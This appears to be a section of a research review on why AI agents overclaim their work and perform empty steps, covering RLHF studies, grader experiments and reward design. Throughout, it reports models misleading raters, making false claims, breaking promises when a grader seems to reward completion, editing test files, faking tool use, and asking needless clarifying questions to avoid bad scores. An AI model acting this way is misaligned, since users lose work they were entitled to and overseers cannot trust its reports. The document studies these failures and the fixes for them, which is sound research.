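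### Which findings apply to AI agents

Training favours behaviour that scores well, so an agent could develop some of the same habits as human workers without sharing their motives. It has no salary, career or reputation among colleagues, and it doesn't get tired. The table lists what each workplace finding depends on and how it might apply to agents.

| Finding | What it depends on | How it might apply to agents |
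|---|---|---|
| Staff do what earns rewards (Kerr) | A reward that can change behaviour | Applies directly, since training has this effect |
| Bonuses draw effort from unmeasured tasks (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Tasks that compete, with one outside the measure | Applies where computation is limited or one statement rules out another |
| Employees lobby their managers (Milgrom) | A manager with discretion, and employees with a stake in the decision | Requires only a grader whose score the agent's messages can change |
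| Being seen improves a person's image (Elsbach and Cable) | The observer's habits of judgement | Depends on whether raters and AI graders judge agents in a similar way |
| Consultants conceal shorter hours (Reid) | Fear of the penalty for admitting them | Fear is unnecessary if concealment scores better |
| Workers hide better methods (Bernstein) | Noticing observers and expecting trouble from them | Applies only if the agent behaves differently when it seems to be observed |

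The factory result is the hardest to apply to AI agents. Workers used one method in front of managers and another when they were alone. If evaluators scored every run on whether an agent followed the official procedure, training would teach the agent to always follow it, even when a better method existed. To behave like the factory workers, the agent would need to have learned the better method and to recognise when nobody was checking.

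People can also respond to a reward system as soon as someone explains it, whereas training can reinforce only what an agent does during training. For example, an agent that never falsely claimed success in training could not be rewarded for it. This difference may be shrinking, since Højmark and colleagues found that o3's beliefs about the grader had a greater effect on its behaviour later in training.

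Human motives may still affect agents indirectly. Language models learn from text that includes status reports and accounts of finished projects, written by people who wanted to impress their bosses. An agent could therefore imitate the way these people present their work even if no evaluator had rewarded it for doing so. Research on workplaces can't show whether an agent learned this behavior from such text or from training on scores, because either would make it sound like an employee trying to look busy.

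## Whether training on approval causes the behaviour

An agent that sounds like an employee trying to look busy could have learned this from its training scores or from human writing. Researchers can distinguish the two causes by comparing the same model before and after training on a score and checking whether its claims about its work changed more than the work itself.

### Raters with a few minutes to decide

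Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem (34 on average).

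The researchers trained small models with reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the models for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests.

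Afterwards, 35 people judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
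| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three experiments. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training (last row), false approvals rose by 24.1 points for reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points for programming. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the raters would have achieved by guessing at random.

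The raters used the full three minutes on reading answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they didn't put in less effort after training. But the kind of mistake they had to catch changed. The reading model's arguments had sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, whereas after training they were consistent and their fabricated evidence was more believable. The trained programming model's code had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed.

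Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work, reran its code and found serious problems, which they report in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025). In the reading experiments, the reward model scored each argument without the passage, using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could not assess whether the argument was true. The model in training received only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer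 the question, and it rated 86% to 89% of them insufficient.

A model in this position can raise its score only by arguing more persuasively, not by answering correctly more often. In the critics' reruns, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline and, according to the critics, mentioned neither limitation in their paper.

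Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. The reward rose along with accuracy, and they found no sign that the language model was exploiting the reward model.

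The correction changed several things at once, so the critics also tested the new model and prompts with the missing text left out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer, but the older model or its prompts must also have contributed to the original result. The critics did not repeat the human ratings, so people might still find the corrected model's remaining mistakes more convincing than before.

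In a reply that appears alongside the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately built flaws into the reward models to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also say they never prompted the model to deceive humans or rewarded it for doing so, and that popular training software often shortens inputs. The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing, because a person with three minutes can still look up a quotation, as the raters in this study could, while the reward model had no text to check it against.

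Nobody disputes that raters approved more wrong answers after training. But in the reading experiments, the grader couldn't see the evidence and the model couldn't find the answer, an extreme case of the partial view that Lang and colleagues analysed. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment measured it.

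The criticism weakens the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that experiment did not include human approval. The experiment shows that a model trained to pass two easy tests writes incorrect programs that also pass the easy tests people think of. This finding may be more relevant to coding agents, since developers often train them on test results.

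### Telling customers what they want to hear

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler situation in *Machine Bullshit*, controlling what information the model had. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for the truth. In their simulated shop, a customer asks an AI assistant for a product with a particular feature. The assistant may have information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it doesn't, or no information either way. The customer can see only the price.

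The researchers compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often one of the models, Llama-3-8B, claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

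To find out whether the model had become confused about the facts, the researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They combined these probabilities with its claims in an index:

BI = 1 − |r|

The index is calculated from r, the correlation between the probability that the model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. It is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims, so it seems to have kept most of its knowledge but stopped reporting it.

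An assistant with no information about a feature is in much the same position as a coding agent that hasn't run the tests. The assistant could say it doesn't know, but a confident answer pleases the customer more. False claims became most common in this situation.

Liang and colleagues also used an AI judge to look for four kinds of misleading language. After RLHF, empty rhetoric rose by 39.8%, vague qualifiers by 26.8%, unverified claims by 55.6% and paltering (using true statements to mislead) by 57.8%. During the same training, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

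Empty rhetoric had no detectable effect on the quality of customers' purchases, but the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled, from −0.49 to −0.89 on the study's measure of utility. If the same holds for agents, a padded work report does less harm than a short one that lists the tests that passed but omits the one that failed.

The effect was much smaller outside the shop. In a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant, each of the four kinds of language increased by roughly 8% to 10%. The labels are also uncertain, because the people who checked the AI judge's work often disagreed about what counted. But the false claims in the table don't depend on those labels, only on whether the assistant's statement matched the information it had. Those false claims are good evidence that training on approval can lead a small model to make false claims that customers can't check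 before giving a rating.

### Assurances written for an AI grader

The same thing can happen with no people involved. The simulator mentioned earlier, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes more fully, raised its scores by adding assurances of success to the tool outputs it predicted. An AI grader scored most of its predictions from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. A smaller part of the reward came from programs that checked whether a prediction was correct.

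Assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" raised the simulator's scores, as did repeating key terms from the grader's instructions. In response, the developers relied partly on checking programs, told the grader to judge predictable content only by exact match, and hid the simulator's reasoning from the grader.

The source doesn't report how often this happened or how many points it gained, so the case shows that training can produce unfounded assurances, but not how strong the effect is. The case is also limited because the simulator wasn't describing its own work. But an agent that practised inside it might see its actions reported as successful when the real tool would have returned an error.

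*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar result from a system that improved an agent by rewriting its instructions. The system found that an AI grader gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. Scores rose, although the explanations had no more substance. The two systems optimised in different ways, so the common cause is probably the grader, and any method that searches hard enough for higher scores may find the same weakness.

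### Opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards

Neither of these cases shows whether a model connects its claims with a grader, because a model can learn a rewarded phrase without representing the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested for this connection in versions of o3 from different points in training.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, because a capable model might have recognised the test if they had put the grader's preferences in a prompt. One copy learned that OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

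In the test described earlier, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its coding task without one. The later version broke its promise 87% of the time with one belief and 9% with the other, a much wider gap than the earlier version's. In one published example, the later version recalled that leadership treated deception as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

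The later version's rate before it read any of the documents was also close to 87%, so reading that the grader rewarded completion changed little, as if the model had already been acting on that assumption. A model that tended to finish regardless of the grader would have started from the same rate, but its rate should not have changed so much after it read that the grader preferred honesty.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations by testing the model on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When two of these other authorities disagreed, the effect of the documents changed little during training. If later versions had just been better at absorbing documents, they should have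 responded more strongly to every authority.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 by rewarding them for passing coding tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The same kind of training can evidently affect models very differently. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose after training from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

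These experiments are the best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a large model's honesty depend on what it predicts the grader will reward. Most of the tasks were short, and the o3 results come from a single training run. The experiments also used an automated code grader, so the results may not apply to approval from people.

### OpenAI's explanation of o3

The released version of o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks when it hadn't. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), models may learn some of this behaviour from deceptive text in pretraining, and may also learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident, cheat or "trick" fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

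OpenAI knows more than outsiders about how it trained o3, which gives this explanation some weight. But the company does not estimate how much each source contributed or describe an experiment that separated them.

OpenAI rewarded o3's successor for honestly admitting failure on impossible tasks. On coding tasks with an obstacle it couldn't overcome, the new model gave deceptive responses 17% of the time, compared with 47% for o3. This suggests that changing the reward can change the behaviour, although the two models also differed in other ways. It doesn't show that the old reward caused the behaviour, since rewarding honesty could also suppress a habit learned from text.

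### Training that did not make false claims more common

Training on an imperfect grader's scores doesn't always increase pretence. *Agent-R²* (2026) trained agents for office work and other professional tasks, first on example runs and then by reinforcement learning with a rubric. The task completion rate rose to 90.9%, and agents rechecked almost everything they delivered. Cases where an agent bypassed the work fell to 16% after training on examples and 11% after reinforcement learning. The graders could compare finished documents, and the example runs had already taught the agents to look for evidence and check it.

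Training may also change how convincing a model's false claims are more than how often it makes them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model that deceived in 51% of cases when it had an incentive to. Only one of the methods tested, which trained for honesty and took account of outcomes, clearly changed this rate, reducing it to 40%. Another kind of fine-tuning raised the success rate of the model's lies in a control condition from 41% to about 76%, even when the training was meant to promote honesty. The model received little training, so the lack of other effects isn't conclusive. But a developer who only counted false claims would have missed the change in how often they succeeded.

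### Other explanations for overclaiming

The experiments on approval involved shop assistants, answers to reading-comprehension questions, and simulated tool outputs. An agent might report reviewing 80 files after opening 11 for several reasons other than training on approval.

The approval that causes the behaviour may come from AI graders rather than people, with the rest of the causal chain unchanged. AI graders now provide much of the reward for open-ended tasks, and the Qwen-AgentWorld case shows that their preferences are enough to produce false assurances. Giving human raters more time won't help if AI graders score the work. The two sources are hard to separate completely, though, because AI graders have often learned from human preferences.

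On short, easy tasks, an agent that says it has finished nearly always has. In training, it could learn to end every run with "done" without ever being rewarded for a false claim, then keep the habit on longer tasks even when it hasn't finished. Smyth and colleagues include this among their possible explanations.

Training on test results might not correct the habit. If all eight attempts in the earlier example, three of which passed, ended with the same claim of success, the pushes on that claim would add up to 3 × 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = 0, and training would leave it roughly as common as before. If some of the failed attempts had admitted failure, they would have received the same push of −0.375 as those that claimed success, so admitting failure would have had no advantage.

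*EnvOpt* (2026) describes a system that builds training tasks for agents. In one recorded case, a truthful reply and a false claim of completion both earned the full reward because the grading program checked only the final state.

Models may first learn the behaviour by imitating people, who often write confident status reports, and training may then strengthen it. Some false claims appeared before RLHF in these experiments. Liang and colleagues' model made them in 11.8% of cases where its information showed the feature was missing, and Wen and colleagues' reading model invented evidence both before and after training. But imitation doesn't explain why the false claims by Liang and colleagues' model rose from 11.8% to 67.9% after RLHF, or why o3's honesty came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

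Limited ability might also explain the behaviour. An agent might leave files unread because the task is too hard, or misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did. Smyth and colleagues made sure all the files fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Most of the models also covered every file in some of their runs, so the task was feasible. Losing track is harder to rule out, because an agent can have a record of its work in the context window and still use it incorrectly when writing the report. But a confused agent should sometimes underreport its work, so errors that nearly always favour the agent would count against this explanation.

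**Penalties for long runs.** Developers have reasons to penalise wasted computation, but such penalties could teach agents to stop early. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a complete review and proportional credit for a partial one, and training deducts 0.005 points for each file opened. The table shows the resulting scores when the grader relies on the agent's report and when it checks which files the agent opened.

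| What the agent does | Trusting grader, no deduction | Trusting grader, with deduction | Checking grader, with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens 80 files and says so | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Opens 11 and claims 80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Opens 11 and admits it | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without the penalty for long runs, a grader that accepts reports unchecked gives a full review and a false claim of one the same score. With the penalty, that grader scores the false claim higher, while a grader that checks the report still scores the full review higher. The penalty can therefore explain the skipped files, and combined with a grader that can't check, it can also explain the false report.

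### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher could start with one pretrained model and fine-tune it on example runs in which every report matches the transcript. Copies of this model would then train for the same number of steps on the same long but feasible file reviews, and the copies in each comparison would differ in only one way. The table lists the most useful comparisons.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
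|---|---|---|
| Human raters who see only the report, and raters who also see a list of the files opened | Approval based on a partial view | False claims rise only when raters see the report alone |
| AI graders and human raters, both with the report alone | Habits particular to AI graders | False claims rise more with AI graders |
| Practice on short tasks that agents always finish, and on long ones they often don't, with rewards for accurate reports in both | Claiming and doing never came apart | False claims on new long tasks appear only after practice on short ones |
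| The model before and after reinforcement learning | Imitation of human writing | False claims are already as common before it |
| Training with and without a deduction for long runs | Penalties for length | Agents skip more files with the deduction |
| The agent's report, and its answer when asked afterwards to list the files it opened | Limited ability | The list contains the same errors as the report |

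The main measurement should be the share of incomplete reviews that the agent reports as complete. A count of false claims would be misleading, because an agent that finishes more reviews has fewer opportunities to make one. The test tasks should differ from the training tasks, to show whether the behaviour carries over. Another copy of the agent should train on randomly assigned scores, to show any change that comes from additional training alone.

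More than one explanation could be right. If agents made false claims before reinforcement learning, and only those whose raters saw nothing but the report made more of them afterwards, then the agents probably learned the habit from human writing and training on approval probably strengthened it.

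## Rewards for taking a step rather than for what it achieves

An agent can also learn to perform useless steps even when no evaluator misjudges its work. If the scoring rule rewards a step whenever the agent takes it, training will favour that step whether or not it helps achieve the result.

Developers have good reason to reward steps, because an agent may rarely succeed at the whole task. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and makes eight attempts per round of training. In about 92% of rounds, all eight will fail. Every attempt then gets the same score, so none differs from the group's average and training has nothing to reinforce.

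An agent may also make hundreds of tool calls before a test suite runs, and one score at the end can't separate the useful calls from the wasted ones. Developers therefore add process rewards, which are scores for intermediate steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four versions of a model, from successive points in training, on one difficult task. The first three versions all failed, so a score for the final result could not distinguish them. However, the share of the work's stages that met their goals rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6, before the fourth version solved the task. The later versions had trained on these stage scores, so part of the rise could have come from learning to satisfy the scoring. But the eventual solution suggests that much of the progress was real.

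### A bicycle that went in circles

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published a simple example of a process reward going wrong. They were training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. An untrained agent would almost never reach the goal by chance, so they also rewarded it for moving towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near its starting point, earning a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

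The table shows a simplified circle that starts 100 metres from the goal. The first reward gives 1 point for each 10 metres gained and nothing for distance lost. The second also deducts 1 point for each 10 metres lost.

| Move | Distance to the goal | Reward for approaching only | Reward for the change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m → 90 m | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 90 m → 80 m | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 80 m → 90 m | 0 | −1 |
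| 4 | 90 m → 100 m | 0 | −1 |
| Whole circle | Back at 100 m | +2 | 0 |

If reaching the goal is worth 5 points, riding straight there earns 15 points in total under either rule. An agent that circles instead has 16 points after eight circles under the first rule and can keep collecting more, but it earns nothing by circling under the second.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised the second rule. They gave each state s a potential, Φ(s), which is a number that estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

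F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. In the bicycle example, γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, in tens of metres.

The formula works because the terms cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms disappear, and the same thing happens at every later move. After T moves, the extra rewards total

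γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is set to zero when a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on the starting point. The same is true of a run that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The agent therefore gets the same total from the extra rewards whether it reaches the goal, falls off or keeps circling, so they don't change which policy is best. Ng and his colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form leads to the wrong policy in at least some environments.

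For a coding agent, the potential could be the number of tests that pass. Going from 12 passing tests to 15 would earn 3 points, breaking those three would lose 3, and rerunning the tests without changing the code would earn nothing. A reward for running the tests doesn't have this form, because the agent receives it whatever the result.

This protection also means the extra rewards have no effect when training compares the total scores of several attempts, as in the method described earlier. All the attempts start from the same place, so the extra rewards add the same amount to each total and don't change the comparison. They can help only if training credits individual steps. The formula also can't correct a mistaken score for the final result, such as a reward for a false report.

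### Searches that do not affect the answer

Research agents answer questions by searching the web and other sources over several steps. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, give the usual reward for training them as

R = λR_format + (1 − λ)R_answer

R_format measures whether the agent's messages and tool calls follow the required structure, R_answer measures whether the final answer is correct, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term depends on whether the agent used what it found. Suppose λ is 0.2 and two agents follow the format and answer correctly. One takes its answer from a document it found, while the other searches, ignores the results and answers from memory. Both score 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

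Ma and colleagues call the second agent's behaviour tool-call hacking, which they define as earning a high reward by meeting the format and answer requirements without basing its reasoning or actions on what the tools return. The agent's answer may be right during training, but it will also rely on its memory when that memory is wrong, and the searches will make the answer look researched. Ma and colleagues limit the term to tools that retrieve information, because errors from running code are usually easier to see.

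They looked for two signs of the problem. The first is that the agent keeps using the same tool regardless of the question. They trained DeepResearcher+, a version of the research agent DeepResearcher with more tools. Of its tool calls, 94.6% were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page to read it. This alone doesn't show that the searches were useless, since the short extracts in search results sometimes contain the answer. But the extra tools didn't help much either, as DeepResearcher+ scored lower than the original on five of seven question sets.

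The second, more direct sign is that changing what a tool returns doesn't change what the agent does next. In an extreme test, the researchers kept the structure of a tool's response but replaced the text with the word "content". DeepResearcher often continued as if it had found the information and named what it would check next. Ma and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern but give only one example and no rate, so it is unclear how often the agent ignored ordinary search results.

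Their alternative, Proof-of-Use, tries to reward the use of evidence. After each tool response, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it relied on. It gains a point if the citations are valid and consistent with that statement, and loses one otherwise. An agent could still collect this reward by citing any document it had received, so the researchers added a second reward that tests whether the evidence matters:

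R_pt = s(q′ − q)

The agent's probability of calling the results helpful is q before the researchers alter the evidence and q′ after. If the agent called the results helpful, the researchers replace the cited text with something off-topic and set s to −1, which rewards a drop in probability. An agent whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, and one whose probability stays the same earns nothing. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the researchers insert a relevant-looking passage and set s to +1, which rewards a rise.

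A third reward is for the final answer. Early in training, it mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent gets more questions right, correctness counts for more. The overall reward is the average of the three rewards, or −1 if the format is invalid.

The table compares the resulting agent with DeepResearcher+, which had the same tools. An AI judge scored the answers to each question set.

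| Question set | DeepResearcher+ | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 61.2 |

Proof-of-Use also used an AI judge in training, which might have given it an advantage in these scores. It still led on all seven sets when scored by word overlap with the correct answer, though by only 0.6 points on Bamboogle and 1.6 on TriviaQA. Its score also dropped less when the researchers gave the agents an irrelevant tool on a set of biomedical questions, falling from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

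The altered-evidence test may not explain all of these gains, because Proof-of-Use first trained its agent on example runs written by GPT-5 and introduced several new rewards at once. The test also measures the agent's judgement of the evidence rather than its answer, so an agent could learn to recognise relevant text and still answer from memory. And the inserted passages need not be true, so the reward may teach an agent to accept anything that sounds relevant. Even so, when its tool returned only the word "content", the Proof-of-Use agent reported finding nothing relevant and decided to try another tool.

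### Rerunning a test to satisfy a judge

Wang, Friedland and colleagues encountered a similar problem with coding agents. Their system divides a task into stages, such as finding the cause of a bug or repairing it, and gives each stage a goal. Programs check some goals, and an AI judge assesses those that require interpretation. One possible goal is for the agent to repeatedly try to fix a fault and test the result. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

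They responded by adding a third kind of reward to those for the final result and for each stage. Programs check every step for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing, and penalize any step that has one. Other steps earn no bonus, so the agent can't raise its score by making more calls of an approved kind.

The table shows how the three rewards combine for a single step.

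| Final result | Stage | Ordinary step | Step with a penalised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Judged complete | 1.5 | −1 |
| Solved | Judged incomplete | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failed | Judged complete | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failed | Judged incomplete | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Ordinary steps in a solved task always score higher than any step in a failed one, so the agent can't make up for failure by completing stages. The system uses these combined scores only when all attempts at a problem failed or at least 75% succeeded. Otherwise, it uses the final result alone.

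When every attempt fails, the penalty still leaves a small incentive to fake a stage. A repeated command that gets the judge to mark a stage complete scores −1, while an ordinary step in a stage the judge marks incomplete scores −1.2. Without the penalty, the advantage of faking would be much larger.

The penalty worked well in practice. The researchers trained a small model for 30 steps with and without it, then tested both versions on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The version trained with the penalty solved 56.0% of the problems, compared with 49.4% for the version trained without it. The version trained without the penalty repeated commands 66.8% more often than the model had before training, and it made 18.7% more tool calls than the version trained with the penalty. Many of the extra commands only printed text or reread something, a behaviour that almost disappeared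 with the penalty.

The model had solved 44.0% of the problems before training, so the version trained without the penalty improved even as it learned to do more busywork. A developer who tracked only the success rate would not have noticed the busywork.

The programs can catch only the patterns that someone has listed, and repeating a command is sometimes useful, as when an agent reruns a test to see whether a failure is intermittent. A penalty can also teach an agent not to act. In this system, the reward for the final result counteracts that, because an agent that does nothing will fail the task.

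### Using the browser as a calculator

OpenAI found an empty step of this kind in a released product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. A user who saw that the model had used the browser might reasonably assume it had looked something up.

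Williams and colleagues classify the behaviour as reward hacking but don't identify the reward that produced it. A reward for any use of the web tool would be enough to produce it, since a call that adds two numbers would count as much as one that finds a source. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses a different name for the behaviour, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". This name suggests another possible advantage, that a calculation gives the model no web page to cite.

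OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the releases it compared. It also tracked "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. The table gives the rates for later models per 100,000 ChatGPT replies and the forecast for GPT-5.4.

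| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

Calculator hacking became much rarer after GPT-5.1 but more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, reaching about one reply in 2,800 with GPT-5.4. Needless confirmation fell by more than half. An AI grader produced the counts. The total includes replies for which the model had no reason to use the browser, so the rate per browser use would be higher. The sample excluded OpenAI's coding product, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about agents on long tasks.

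The researchers produced the forecast by taking real conversations with GPT-5.2 and having GPT-5.4 write the next reply. After GPT-5.1's release, they found that an automated review of the same kind of simulation would have caught calculator hacking before that release. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 behaviours they tracked. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. A habit that depends on how a tool responds may be particularly hard to measure before release.

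OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on typical ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.5 had higher rates of some misaligned behaviours than GPT-5.4 and lower rates of others. It also reports that these estimates probably have a meaningful bias.

To reduce needless confirmation, developers need a reward that distinguishes questions that only postpone the work from those an agent should ask, rather than one that penalises every question. OpenAI trains its models to ask before taking high-risk actions on a computer, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a separate test of whether they do. The largest GPT-5.6 model scored 0.98 out of 1 on financial transactions and 0.93 on general confirmations.

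### Asking questions to avoid a bad score

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has explained how one of its rewards encouraged unnecessary questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' behaviour. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards and trains on them. It tests the new version for serious regressions before releasing it, and can complete the whole cycle in about five hours.

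Part of Composer's reward came from its edits to users' code. The model could avoid a bad score for an edit by not making it, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. They say the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward unchanged.

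For example, suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1, and a question scores 0. If an edit has probability p of being good, its expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1.

| Chance of a good edit | Expected score for editing | Score for a question | Better-paid choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | Edit |
| 60% | +0.2 | 0 | Edit |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 | Ask |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | Ask |

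Under this rule, the model scores best by asking a question whenever an edit is more likely to be bad than good, even if the request is clear and the answer won't help. Deducting 0.4 points for each question would make editing the better choice whenever it had more than a 30% chance of success. But a fixed deduction would also discourage useful questions, so the score would need to reflect whether the answer led to a better edit.

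Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and then modified the reward to stabilise that rate. The company doesn't specify the modification, so other developers can't tell whether it distinguished useful questions from evasive ones or discouraged all questions.

Composer also learned a second way to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor describes these calls as deliberate, but a model could learn the habit without any plan. When a valid call led to failure, training made such calls less likely on similar tasks. Training never did the same to invalid calls, because Cursor had discarded those examples, so their share could grow. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and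 scoring them as failures.

The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a trial with users. It reports that edits remaining in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These figures are for the whole training method and don't show how much either correction contributed. The first measure also counts faulty edits that users haven't noticed.

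### Design errors and human approval

In the experiments on training for approval, evaluators gave higher scores to work that only seemed better. An error in the scoring rule can produce similar behaviour even if every evaluator judges correctly. If an evaluator who saw everything would still not have prevented the problem, the scoring rule is probably the cause.

| Case | Why the empty step paid | Would a fully informed evaluator have prevented it? |
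|---|---|---|
| Circling bicycle | The rule ignored movement away from the goal | No, since the measurements were already correct |
| Decorative searches | The reward covered only format and the final answer | Only if the rule also scored the use of evidence |
| Repeated tests | An AI judge took repetition for effort | Probably, if the judge recognised that nothing had changed |
| Calculator hacking | Unknown | Depends on which reward produced it |
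| Composer's questions | Questions avoided the risk of a bad edit | No, since the rule gave questions no cost |

Composer's reward depended partly on human responses, but the model could learn to ask questions whether or not users liked them, because asking avoided the penalty for a bad edit. Better-informed users would not have fixed this, but Cursor could correct the reward rule without changing anything its users saw.

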